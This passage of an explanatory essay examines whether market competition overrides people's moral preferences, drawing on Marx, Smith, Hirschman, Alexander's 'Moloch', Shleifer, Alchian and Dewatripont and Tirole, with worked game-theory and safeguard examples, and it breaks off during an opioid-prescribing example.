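# Can economic competition override the moral preferences of individuals?

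## What does it mean for competition to override people's morals?

Economic competition is rivalry for something that not every rival can have, such as customers, jobs, investment or market share. Economists mostly value it because it lowers prices and rewards firms that produce more cheaply. People have disputed its effect on morals since the eighteenth century, when several philosophers argued that commerce made people gentler and more honest. Their nineteenth-century critics replied that competition forced employers to do harm regardless of what they wanted. The modern version of the critics' claim is that firms, governments and whole societies can end up doing things that few or none of their members want, because those that hold back lose out to rivals that don't.

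The Staffordshire potteries of the 1860s are an early case. Children worked long hours there, and in early 1863 the owners of 26 firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to restrain the practice. Marx quotes their petition in *Capital Volume One* (1867), from the report of an official inquiry into child labour. The owners deplored the evils of the trade and wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. An owner who sent the children home early on his own would have paid more to make each plate, and his customers could have bought from a rival pottery.

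### The test for override

A person has a moral preference for something if they want it for moral reasons and would give something up to get it. The Staffordshire owners had one if they would have accepted some loss of income to shorten the children's working day. An owner who disapproved of the hours but would not have given up any income to change them had an opinion rather than a moral preference.

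Competition overrides a moral preference when it produces an outcome that people would reject if everyone affected could vote, the result bound them all, and each bore a share of the cost. Consumers must be among the voters, because producers voting alone would approve almost any rule that let them all raise prices together. The vote must be binding because every member of a voluntary pact has a reason to break it. Competition must also be the cause of the outcome. A pottery owner with no rivals might have worked children just as long, and in that case competition would not be to blame.

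Something close to such a vote took place in the Lancashire cotton mills when employers were campaigning against the Ten Hours Act of 1847, partly on the ground that workers wanted longer hours. The factory inspector Leonard Horner had 10,270 men in 181 factories questioned. According to Marx, who took the figures from Horner's reports, about 70 percent favoured ten hours and hardly any favoured the old twelve. Some men on ten shillings a week had lost one shilling to a general wage cut and another one and a half to the shorter day, and many of them still said they preferred ten hours. Most of the men then working twelve to fifteen hours said they would prefer ten for less pay, but that others would immediately take their places if they refused the longer hours. These were answers to an official who supported the Act, not ballots, and the men wanted rest for themselves, which is not a moral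 preference. But the test is meant to detect this same gap between what people do and what they would choose together.

Two other situations look like competition overriding people's morals. In the first, people care about the harm, but not enough to bear their share of the cost of ending it, even if everyone else did too. The market outcome then reflects their weak preference. In the second, people want different things, so any outcome will displease some of them.

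Eggs show how hard the three can be to tell apart. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why Don't People Vote Like They Shop?* that 63 percent of California's voters chose to ban small cages for laying hens in 2008, when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost about a dollar a dozen more in American supermarkets, a premium of 56 percent. Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year (NC State 2022), so at that premium switching would cost each of them roughly $25 a year. Suppose a shopper buys caged eggs but would pay the $25 if everyone else did too and every hen left its cage. Her preference has been overridden, because her $25 alone would change the lives of very few hens. If she would refuse to pay even on those terms, her preference is weak.

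The actual ballot doesn't show which shopper is typical. It banned a way of producing eggs only within California, so voters could hope to keep buying cheap ones from elsewhere. In *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop?*, Lusk reports that a colleague called the result an "unfunded mandate", a cost that voters placed on farmers after declining to pay it as shoppers. Choices' *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?* raises the possibility that people misunderstand the different housing systems. The 37 percent who voted no simply disagreed with the ban. A question that includes the price gives a better approximation. In a survey that Faunalytics summarises in *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, researchers asked residents of three states with cage-free laws how much they would have to save on eggs before they would vote for repeal. But that vote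 was hypothetical, and neither it nor the real ballot could include the hens, who bear the harm.

### Three channels

Competition can change people's conduct without changing their values. In the incentive channel, it increases what they lose by acting on a moral preference, so they act against it. The economist Andrei Shleifer adds in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that when unethical conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and with them the earnings of business owners, who then have less to spend on behaving well. His examples include child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company accounts. If this channel is at work, conduct should worsen as the number of competitors grows, while stated beliefs stay the same, and the people concerned should welcome a rule that binds all of them. The potters' petition fits this pattern, though not conclusively, because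 large established firms can also profit from a rule that burdens small ones more, and firms seeking that advantage would have used the same moral language.

Market behaviour alone is a poor guide to what people care about. *Incentives and Ethics*, a theoretical paper on competing suppliers, cites work by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011) and by Sobel (2015) that identified conditions under which people who care about others produce the same market outcome as perfectly selfish people. Under those conditions, an observer could not tell the two groups apart from prices and quantities alone.

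Selection can override people's morals even if nobody gives in. Those who act on a moral preference lose market share, money or power to those who do not, and the harmful practice spreads because those who use it grow. Marx also records an example from the cotton town of Blackburn around 1871. Cotton had become expensive, and the mill owners agreed to run shorter hours for a fixed period. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. The owners had cut hours for commercial reasons, but cutting them out of conscience would have exposed the small mills to the same losses. To detect selection, a researcher has to follow the same firms over time and see whether the scrupulous ones shrink or close while hardly any firm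 changes its practices.

In the value-change channel, taking part in competition changes what people believe is right. Evidence for it must come from comparing people who have experienced different amounts of competition, looking at either their beliefs or their choices when acting well requires no sacrifice. The voting test can miss this channel. Mill owners who have come to think a fourteen-hour day is good for children will vote to keep it, so the test will show no override, even though competition may have changed their morals more than in any other case. Anyone using the test therefore has to specify whether the voters are people as they were before competition changed them or as they are now. The change may also be for the better. Shleifer suggests that competition raises incomes in the long run, and that richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct and may also come to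 hold better views of what is ethical.

### The prisoner's dilemma

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. When a buyer and seller agree on the price of a plate, the child who worked late to make it has no part in that agreement. A seller's choice can also harm his rivals, and he has no reason to take that harm into account.

Suppose two potteries each choose between short and long hours for the children they employ. If both choose the same hours, each earns a profit of 10, even if the hours are long, because competition forces them to pass the saving on to customers as lower prices. If only one chooses long hours, it undercuts the other and earns 16, while its rival earns 4. Each owner dislikes working children long hours and would give up 3 in profit to avoid it, so the table below subtracts 3 from his profit whenever he chooses long hours. In each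 cell, the first number is the outcome's value to owner A and the second is its value to owner B.

| | B: short hours | B: long hours |
|---|---|---|
| A: short hours | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| A: long hours | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

A does better with long hours whether B runs short hours (13 against 10) or long ones (7 against 4). B's position is the same, so both run long hours and end with 7, though both would get 10 if they both kept short hours. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by changing only his own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player has one choice that is better for him whatever the other does, but both are worse off when they both make it. Neither owner is selfish, since the numbers already subtract 3 for the moral loss of running long hours. But keeping short hours costs an owner 6 in profit whatever the other does, which outweighs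 that loss. An owner whose conscience was worth more than 6 would keep short hours, but if his rival did not, he would be left with a profit of 4 and exposed to selection. With many players instead of two, the same structure is one form of what some writers call a multipolar trap.

A small change in the figures would remove the override without changing what the owners do. If plates sold badly at the higher price, so that each owner earned only 6 when both kept short hours, long hours would still be the better choice for each. But both owners would now value that outcome at 7 and the alternative at 6, so they would turn down a binding rule requiring short hours, because their preference for short hours is weak. The table also leaves out the customers, who pay less when both firms run long hours. If the customers would vote to keep the cheap plates, the owners' complaint is a disagreement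 with them.

### The dispute from Montesquieu to Hirschman

The optimistic view of commerce came first, but Montesquieu, who held it, also saw moral harm in commerce. In Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he called it almost a general rule that gentle morals and commerce go together. He thought commerce cured destructive prejudices by spreading knowledge of how other nations live. Céline Spector, in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, notes that "commerce" then also meant communication among people, so part of his claim is about contact between strangers and has little to do with competition. But he also thought that commerce corrupts pure morals, though it softens barbarous ones, and that where people are moved only by the spirit of commerce, they sell every human action and moral virtue. In his view, commerce gives people a sense of exact justice that keeps them from robbing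 each other, but also from neglecting their own interests for someone else's sake. He remarked that hospitality was rare in trading countries and common among bandits.

In a passage from his lectures on jurisprudence, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Adam Smith argues that commerce makes people in any country more honest and punctual, out of self-interest. A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating. In another passage, reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*, Smith says commerce prevents crime because it gives common people better wages and frees them from dependence on a master. The argument from reputation holds for customers, who can find out that they were cheated and go elsewhere. But a dealer's concern for his reputation does not protect a child in the workshop unless customers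 care about the child and know how the plates were made.

Marx wrote about people in that unprotected position. He argued that overwork did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual employer, because free competition imposed "external coercive laws" on each of them. Marx was hostile to the system and selective in his cases, but he took many of them from the reports of Parliament's own inspectors. The cases also show how much a binding rule depends on enforcement. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to carry them out, and they went unenforced. After the stricter Act of 1833, manufacturers who obeyed it complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who did not. Smith and Marx can both be right, since a firm may treat its customers scrupulously and still harm people who have no business to take elsewhere.

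The economist Albert Hirschman compared the rival traditions in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982). He called the optimistic view the *doux commerce* (gentle commerce) thesis and traced its decline to the Industrial Revolution, which brought to Europe the havoc its traders had until then mostly inflicted abroad. A self-destruction thesis replaced it, holding that markets wear away the moral habits they depend on, such as truthfulness and restraint. Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that capitalism had inherited these habits from earlier societies and was using them up. Two further theses emphasise the feudal past. One holds that surviving feudal institutions and attitudes kept markets from civilising society; the other holds that a feudal past was a blessing and that America suffered from lacking one.

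Hirschman also explained why economists who favoured markets had dropped the gentle-commerce argument. Their proofs of efficiency hold for perfect competition, in which many anonymous buyers and sellers take the price as given and need never meet again. Trust and reputation grow out of continuing relationships, which that model excludes. If this is right, imperfect competition is more likely than perfect competition to improve conduct. Smith's dealer, who makes twenty contracts a day, would lose his reason to be honest as his customers became strangers who could not trace him.

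Hirschman concluded that gentle commerce and self-destruction probably operate together, with markets using up and renewing their moral basis at the same time. He did not measure either effect. Later researchers have tried to, and the sociologists Fourcade and Healy, in *Moral Views of Market Society* (2007), found that the old positions persisted in this work. Walker Wright, in *Is Commerce Good for the Soul?* (2018), reviews the studies that favour the civilising view and finds them persuasive, but he concedes that most of them establish only a correlation, which may exist because honest societies found it easier to build markets.

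## How can competition produce an outcome that no participant wants?

The best-known recent version of the critics' argument is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, the biblical god of child sacrifice, stands for a civilisation that consumes its own people. Alexander used it for a process that nobody controls. Several rivals compete for something, such as profit or territory, and one of them finds he can get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. He prospers, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose their place to him. Once everyone has made it, the rivals are in about the same relative positions as before, but they have lost the thing they valued. The process then repeats with the next value someone can gain by sacrificing.

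Competition can produce an outcome that no participant wants when each competitor gains by sacrificing a value, but all end up worse off once everyone has done so. This is called a multipolar trap. In *Moloch*, an entry in an online forum's wiki, Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues doing the same. They all lose research time, while the total amount of grant money stays the same.

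Zvi Mowshowitz's critical reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen such cases in Alexander's essay. Some work by selection, as when rats overrun an island until only those that do nothing but compete and consume survive. Others work through incentives, as when a sweatshop owner would like to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to cheaper rivals, many of whom may also want to pay more.

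### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), an older text that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex with a warning that it no longer fully reflected his views. In it, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

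Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others notice and copy him. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the 600 farms still filtering earn $300. Yet no farmer gains by switching his filter back on, however many others are polluting, because it would cost him $300 and prevent $1,000 of damage a month, only $1 of it to his own farm.

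Steve next proposes a pact to filter, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the others earn $699. The signatories start to drop out, and the lake fills with waste again. Alexander's solution is to have someone with the power to force every farm to filter.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that people usually deal with the same partners repeatedly, and that cooperation can then benefit them because each can punish the other for cheating. This is a good answer for two potteries but a weaker one for a thousand farms, because a farmer who switches off his own filter to punish Mike costs him only $1 a month and costs everyone who kept the pact just as much. Farmers would need some way to punish Mike alone, such as refusing to deal with him. The FAQ's evidence is the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery, where fishermen saw the danger but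 expected their competitors to catch whatever they left in the sea.

The lake is still a poor model of competition overriding people's morals. The farmers lose only their own income, which they want for ordinary selfish reasons. Competition also has very little effect, since the price of fish never changes. Steve would gain the same $299 from switching off his filter if the other 999 farms sold something else, because the bad outcome comes entirely from the externality. To show what competition adds, the example needs prices that can change and a harm that falls on people other than the farmers.

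### The price of a safeguard

Suppose many identical firms make a product at a cost of 10 a unit. This includes an ordinary return on the owner's money and 2 for a safeguard that keeps fumes away from people who live near the factory. Buyers see no difference between the firms' products, so they buy the cheapest. The price is therefore 10, because a firm that charged more would lose its customers and one that charged less would lose money.

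One firm now drops the safeguard, which cuts its cost to 8 per unit, and charges 9.90, making 1.90 on each unit. A firm that keeps the safeguard sells nothing if it still charges 10 and loses 0.10 per unit if it matches the new price, so it must drop the safeguard too or close. As more firms drop it, they undercut one another until the price reaches 8. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower a standard step by step because each fears losing business to the others.

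| | Price | Profit per unit with the safeguard | Profit per unit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms keep the safeguard | 10 | 0 | – |
| One firm drops it | 9.90 | −0.10 | 1.90 |
| All firms drop it | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| A law requires it | 10 | 0 | 2, for a firm that evades the law |

Profits return to their original level. The first firm to drop the safeguard briefly earned more, but competition then lowered the price by the full saving of 2. A binding rule that restored the safeguard would raise the price back to 10. Buyers would pay 2 more per unit, and owners would earn the same ordinary return as before, though some might leave the trade if buyers bought less at the higher price.

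This makes the owners' opinions a poor guide to whether competition has overridden anyone's moral preference. An owner with even a slight moral objection to the fumes would vote for a rule that cost him nothing, so his vote would not show that he would give anything up. Nintil raises a related doubt about the sweatshop, which is that the owners may not care very much about their workers. In that case, low pay reflects what the owners want and has little to do with a failure to coordinate.

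The buyers would bear the cost of the rule, so the test depends largely on them. Suppose a million of them each buy one unit a year. If each would give up 3 to spare the neighbours, provided all the other buyers did the same, then competition has overridden their preference. If each would give up only 1, their preference is weak. The neighbours also have votes, and their wish for clean air counts towards the value of the safeguard, even if it is purely selfish.

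The test is met only if the people affected value the safeguard at more than 2 a unit in total. Even then, the vote could fail. Suppose 400,000 buyers would pay 6 each and everyone else, including neighbours, would pay nothing. The safeguard is then worth 2.4 million to those buyers, more than its cost of 2 million, but the 600,000 indifferent buyers would vote down a rule that raised everyone's price. This is a disagreement between buyers, unless the 400,000 can arrange to bear more of the cost.

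### Shleifer's five practices

Shleifer uses similar reasoning to explain five practices that people usually blame on greed: child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulation of company accounts, and commercial activity by universities. His argument also applies to owners who are not close to bankruptcy. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and that it is a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as they get richer.

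A firm with loyal customers might sell 10,000 units at a price of 13, earning 30,000 with the safeguard or 50,000 without it. If its rivals drop the safeguard and competition lowers the price to 11, the firm earns 10,000 with the safeguard or 30,000 without it. Keeping the safeguard costs the owner 20,000 in both cases, but that is 40 percent of what he could earn at the higher price and two-thirds at the lower one. An owner who gave up the money when prices were high may refuse to do so now, even though his values are the same.

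Child labour can spread through competition between firms and between families. A firm that hires children undercuts its rivals until they do the same, and a family that sends its children to work gains an advantage over other families in getting food or status.

Whether competition spreads corruption depends largely on whether the bribe saves the firm money. An importer who bribes an official to reduce his customs duty has lower costs than honest importers, who must then bribe as well or lose business. Neither party to the bribe has any reason to report it. But if the official demands a bribe on top of the full duty, the importer's costs go up and he has good reason to complain. Competition among importers therefore spreads only the bribes that cheat the state. Competition for government jobs can spread both kinds. In some countries, senior officials auction off the posts that allow the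 most bribe-taking, and an honest candidate could never earn back the price.

Shleifer draws two of his examples from the bubble in technology shares around 2000, when companies were competing for investors' money. A company that inflated its reported earnings could raise money more cheaply and use its overvalued shares to buy other companies. A company with a low share price risked being bought. Shareholders therefore paid highly for executives who were good at talking up the shares. Universities differ from the other cases because commercial sport, research and online teaching bring in revenue instead of cutting costs. But a university that stays out of them has less to spend on attracting professors and students.

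These arguments explain how a practice spreads, but they don't show that people would vote to end it. Shleifer points out that for many poor families the alternative to child labour is malnutrition, and such families might well reject a ban. Shareholders who sold at the top of the bubble profited from their overpaid executives. Shleifer also reasons from examples and does not measure whether any of the five practices is more common where competition is stronger.

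Shleifer expects little from the usual remedies. Shoppers may one day pay more for shoes made by adults, but a subcontractor who refuses to hire children today will go out of business before then. Protesters can influence Nike because its brand brings in rents, meaning earnings beyond what it needs to stay in business. They can also delay commercialisation at the richest universities. Persuading owners whose firms have no rents achieves little, because they cannot afford to act on their new convictions. Shleifer doubts that regulation will do much better where the state is weak. If a law makes every honest firm charge 10, a firm that evades it can make a profit of 2 a unit, as the last row of the table shows.

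Shleifer answers his own pessimism by pointing out that competition raises incomes in the long run. Growth might raise the amount each buyer would give up, from 1 to 3, to protect the neighbours. But no buyer could protect them alone, so the price could stay at 8 and the fumes would continue. The buyers' preference, previously weak, would now be overridden. Richer voters would support a rule, and a richer state could better enforce it, but growth would not help the neighbours until the rule was passed. His reply is therefore most convincing where the people who grow richer can make law for the place where the harm occurs, and less convincing for a factory in a poor country that exports to a rich one.

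### What holds the process back

Alexander named four things that keep competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competition often rewards things people want, and coordination. Each corresponds to an assumption in the safeguard example.

The example assumed that buyers ignore the fumes. Firms compete by pleasing customers, so competition protects whatever customers can see and will pay for. If enough buyers would pay 2 extra for a product made with the safeguard, a firm that kept it could stay in business at a price of 10. Alexander describes a coffee plantation that cannot let the quality of its beans fall too far. But if the plantation discovers a pesticide that increases its harvest and makes coffee drinkers ill, and the drinkers do not know this, competition pushes it to use the pesticide.

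Coffee drinkers who found out would at least have a selfish reason to stop buying. When the victims are strangers, buyers can know about the harm and still do nothing. In another example from Slate Star Codex, Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who each pay $100 a year, and the nearest rival charges $150. Wanda does something horrible that offends every customer and earns her $10 million a year. Each customer who leaves pays $50 more, and Wanda loses $100 in revenue. Counting revenue alone, she has no reason to stop until 100,000 customers leave. If she loses only a $20 profit on each, the number rises to 500,000. Each customer would be better off staying and letting the others boycott her. But some shoppers will pay more simply because they want no part in a harm, even if leaving doesn't change the result. The more of them there are, the weaker the argument becomes.

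Physical limits matter because cruelty and neglect do not always save money. Alexander gives the example of slavery, where mistreating people beyond a certain point reduces what they produce. In the safeguard example, suppose the fumes also make the firm's own workers ill, which costs the firm 1.50 a unit in lost work. Dropping the safeguard then saves only 0.50 a unit instead of 2. If the lost work cost more than 2 a unit, even an owner who cared only about profit would keep the safeguard.

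Spare resources protect ethical conduct because, as Shleifer argues, firms with rents can afford scruples. How many firms have rents depends on how intense competition is, and Mowshowitz thinks it is usually less intense than the pessimists assume. In *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that when many sellers offer identical goods, buyers know everything about them, and firms can enter and leave freely, competition destroys every value except the one it rewards. But he concludes that such competition is rare, because the world still contains a great deal that people value. He thinks the pessimists have assumed, without noticing, that competition nearly always takes this form.

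His evidence is mostly everyday observation. In *Imperfect Competition* (2019) he reports finding identical packets of butter for $3.19, $3.79 and $4.49 at three supermarkets a few blocks apart. The most expensive packet cost 41 percent more than the cheapest, whereas the safeguard adds only 25 percent to a price of 8. A shop that can charge so much more for the same butter would not lose all its customers over the cost of a safeguard. The comparison somewhat overstates his case, because shops discount some goods and overcharge for others, and the price of a whole basket of groceries may differ much less between shops.

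He also describes farmers' markets, where people pay extra to buy from producers they know, and producers grow what they like even if something else would earn more. But he adds that such markets used to be the norm and that supermarkets, which are closer to perfect competition, have mostly replaced them, roughly as a pessimist would have predicted.

Mowshowitz also reviews Alexander's fourteen cases and notes that in most of them competition has not produced the worst outcome. Coffee is not regularly found to contain poison, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence. This is a fair objection to the view that ruin is inevitable. But it does not show that competitive pressure is weak, since food safety laws help to keep poison out of coffee, and many employers pay more because they have to compete for workers.

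Competitive pressure is greater in some industries than in the safeguard example. Mowshowitz gives ride-hailing and, at times, airlines as cases of what he calls super-perfect competition. Companies enter in the hope of large profits later, cannot easily leave, and end up losing money on what they sell. A company losing money has even less to spend on following its moral preferences than one that breaks even.

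Weak competition allows an owner to behave well but does not ensure it. A firm that can charge 13 may keep the safeguard or drop it and take the extra 2 as profit, and its customers pay the high price either way. Intense competition also does not necessarily make suppliers behave worse. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) argue from a formal model that it does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences.

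Unlike the other three limits, coordination changes the rules under which everyone competes. For Alexander, it requires an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments have both, and guilds, professions and groups of friends who shun a cheat have them to some extent. Nintil adds cartels, citing manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes who faced falling demand and agreed to reduce production in an orderly way instead of ruining one another. This shows that rivals can sometimes cooperate without a government. But manufacturers who can agree to keep a safeguard can also agree to charge 13 for the product, and their customers would have no say in either decision.

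Alexander thought coordination was the only one of the four limits that might last, because technology would weaken the others. Machines do not need the food and rest that limit how hard an owner can drive his workers. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person, the plantation no longer has to offer conditions that attract workers. He also feared that better methods of persuasion would let firms and politicians succeed without giving people what they want. But technology can also strengthen some of the limits. With cheap sensors, the factory's neighbours could find out what they were breathing and help an inspector catch the firm responsible, and Alexander accepted that the internet makes it easier for people to organise.

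Mowshowitz allows that Alexander could be right about a very distant future unlike the present. Until then, he argues, a system that leaves people only what they need to compete also stops them from raising children and maintaining what they have built. Eventually some shock causes it to collapse, and other systems replace it.

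## Do profit-driven firms drive out firms that act on moral concerns?

The idea that profit-driven firms drive out firms that act on moral concerns applies an older argument about why firms seem to maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted that no manager can foresee enough to choose the most profitable course. He thought economists could still often predict what an industry would look like, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners intended.

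Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, though none of them chose it for the petrol and nobody has changed route. If the petrol stations move to another road, a different group gets through. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the argument, in which natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximise profit.

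Alchian's and Friedman's argument easily extends to an owner who pays for a safeguard that buyers don't value, though neither was writing about morals. Selection penalises any preference, good or bad, that costs money, which is why the economist Gary Becker expected competition to weaken employers' racial prejudice.

### What selection requires

Competition drives out firms that act on moral concerns only if they have an unscrupulous rival. Alchian stressed that a firm's survival depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. If all the factories in a trade pay for a safeguard, none is put at a disadvantage. The danger comes from an entrant that doesn't pay and can grow large enough to take their customers.

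Competition drives out a firm that acts on moral concerns only if losses force the firm to close, which depends on how it raises money. Blume and Easley note that a firm that relies on its own past earnings eventually uses them up, while one that needs outside money may find no investors. If investment markets worked perfectly and investors cared only about returns and judged them correctly, a firm that sacrificed profit would never get started. But such a firm may survive if investors misjudge its returns or accept lower ones because they approve of what it does.

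Even then, the most profitable firm may not last longest. Blume and Easley cite work by Dutta and Radner (1999) on firms with uncertain earnings. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of bad years will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that paid out less could outlast a more profitable rival.

Selection also needs time and fairly stable conditions. Alchian expected a new type of firm to dominate only if the new conditions lasted "very long". Early models that supported him held prices fixed, so one type of firm was always the fittest. Blume and Easley's later work let prices change as some firms grew and others shrank. The ranking of firms by profit could then change, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

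Some firms will last for generations by luck, whether or not their scruples cost them money, so the survival of an old, scrupulous firm proves little by itself. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

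### Why the number of rivals may not matter

Dewatripont and Tirole present the main formal challenge to the view that competition worsens conduct. In their model, firms choose a price and a level of moral action, which buyers can see and may value. They found that the level a firm chooses does not depend on how intense competition is, and called this the irrelevance result.

Suppose a factory can clean its fumes to any level, *a*. Buyers know *a* and will each pay 1 more for every point of cleaning, whereas in the earlier safeguard example they ignored the fumes. Cleaning adds *a*²/2 to the cost of each unit, so every further point costs more than the last. The owner has a moral weight of 0.5, meaning he would give up 0.5 on each unit he sells for every point of cleaning.

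Now let him clean slightly more and raise his price by exactly what buyers think the extra cleaning is worth. They are as well off as before, so he keeps the same customers. For each point of extra cleaning, he receives 1 from the buyer and gains 0.5 in moral satisfaction. The extra cost is *a*, because that is the rate at which *a*²/2 rises. He therefore keeps going until

marginal cost = buyers' valuation + his own moral weight

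*a* = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

Every term in this calculation is per unit sold, so the number of customers cancels out. More intense competition makes the seller lower his price to give buyers a better deal, but it does not change the level of cleaning beyond which more cleaning isn't worth its cost.

The example fits the assumptions behind the result, except for one simplification. Costs and moral benefits both grow in proportion to sales, and the owner can change his price freely. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that each further point of moral action does less good than the last, whereas in the example every point does the same amount of good. There is still only one best level of moral action, because each further point costs more than the last.

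A monopolist or a cartel would also choose a cleaning level of 1.5, and would charge more. The test for override requires competition to cause the bad outcome. Suppose each point of cleaning spares the neighbours harm worth 3. Judged by that harm alone, the right level is 3, and the factory stops at half of it. But it would stop there even without rivals, so competition does not cause the shortfall. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (Ponthière and Stevens, 2024) makes a similar point against reading the result as a defence of markets, since conduct that competition leaves unchanged is not necessarily good.

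Shleifer reached the opposite conclusion because he assumed that owners spend less on ethical conduct as they get poorer. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the weight an owner gives to moral concerns is a fixed sum of money per unit, whatever his income, so an owner who would give up 20,000 for the safeguard when rich would still do so after competition had cut his income. This assumption is plausible for small sacrifices but less so for large ones.

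The result also depends on owners caring about consequences, so that harming twice as many people is twice as bad. Some owners may instead care about whether the act itself is wrong, regardless of scale. For them, behaving well costs more as sales grow but brings no more moral satisfaction. Dewatripont and Tirole found that competition then worsens conduct if it makes each firm sell more, and improves it if a fixed number of customers is divided among more firms.

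### Why the most ethical firms are exposed

If all the factory owners give moral concerns the same weight, they all choose *a* = 1.5, and none can undercut the others by being less scrupulous. But an owner who cares only about profit sets his marginal cost equal to the buyers' valuation alone and chooses *a* = 1.

| Per unit sold | Profit-seeker | Ethical firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level of cleaning | 1 | 1.5 |
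| Cost of cleaning | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Value of cleaning to the buyer | 1 | 1.5 |
| Buyer's gain if the firm sells at cost | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The profit-seeker can offer buyers 0.125 more per unit. The ethical firm can accept a smaller profit and stay in business when competition is mild, but if competition is so intense that the profit-seeker sells at cost, the ethical firm must lose 0.125 on every unit to keep its customers.

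With these costs, the disadvantage is half the square of the owner's moral weight, so an owner with small scruples loses very little. If the ethical firm sells 10,000 units a year and has 5,000 in reserve, it will run out of money in four years. An owner with a moral weight of 0.1 would lose only 0.005 a unit, and the same reserve would last him 100 years. Selection could take so long to remove him that chance would probably determine whether his firm survived.

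The more ethical owner might be glad to bear his loss. Each customer he wins from the profit-seeker gets a product made with 1.5 points of cleaning instead of 1, which is worth 0.25 to him, twice what it costs. With unlimited money, he would take the whole market. Dewatripont and Tirole describe the same situation with a saintly supplier and a selfish one, but rule it out by assuming that firms must at least break even. They acknowledge that investors with strong moral preferences might cover the losses, as donors do for some charities.

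Once firms must break even, the irrelevance result no longer holds for the most ethical of them. As competition intensifies, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical profit-making firm, which Dewatripont and Tirole call a race to the ethical bottom among suppliers. In the example, the ethical factory reduces its cleaning from 1.5 towards 1. Non-profits face the same pressure. When competition is intense, a single profit-making firm entering a market of non-profits lowers their conduct from the socially best level to roughly its own. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest that non-profits may need protection from competition.

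Competition lowers cleaning only to 1, not to 0, because buyers pay for cleaning and even a profit-seeker wants their money. Workers and investors can raise this level further. If the factory's workers would accept 0.3 less in pay per unit for each point of cleaning, the profit-seeker would choose 1.3. Buyers, workers and investors reward any firm that behaves well, so competition between firms doesn't eliminate their moral preferences, whereas an owner's preference is a cost only to his own firm.

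Ponthière and Stevens think the exception deserves far more weight than Dewatripont and Tirole give it. They dispute the assumption of flexible prices, under which a firm can set any price, even one below its costs. In their numerical example, a virtuous firm competes with one that has no moral concern and whose moral action stays at 1. The virtuous firm chooses 1.75 as long as profit margins are comfortable, but as competition narrows the margins, its level falls to 1.57, then 1.34 and finally 1.11. Ponthière and Stevens describe this as less ethical suppliers replacing more ethical ones, but the virtuous firm in the example stays open by behaving more like its rival.

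They connect the result to the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1991 that perfect competition drives out virtuous firms just as it drives out wasteful ones. For instance, a firm that spends money on a poor neighbourhood will lose out to one that does not. Baumol did not regret this very much, because he found it frightening that company managers might choose a society's moral goals. He wanted the public to set those goals by law, and considered a firm responsible if it did not fight such laws.

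### Fixed prices and the replacement argument

Firms cannot always change their prices. Governments set fees for many doctors, taxis and notaries. Online services that are already free cannot easily become cheaper. Dewatripont and Tirole's earlier paper, *Incentives and Ethics*, found that competition does worsen conduct when fees are fixed and customers want something harmful.

One of its examples is a doctor who prescribes opioid painkillers. Suppose the pain relief is worth 10 to any patient, and the later harm varies by patient. The drug does more harm than good whenever the harm exceeds 10. But patients in pain may count only half of the later harm, so they want the drug unless the harm exceeds 20. A strict doctor refuses to prescribe it when the harm exceeds 10, while a lenient doctor refuses only when the harm exceeds 20. If the fee is fixed, a doctor can attract patients only by being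 lenient.

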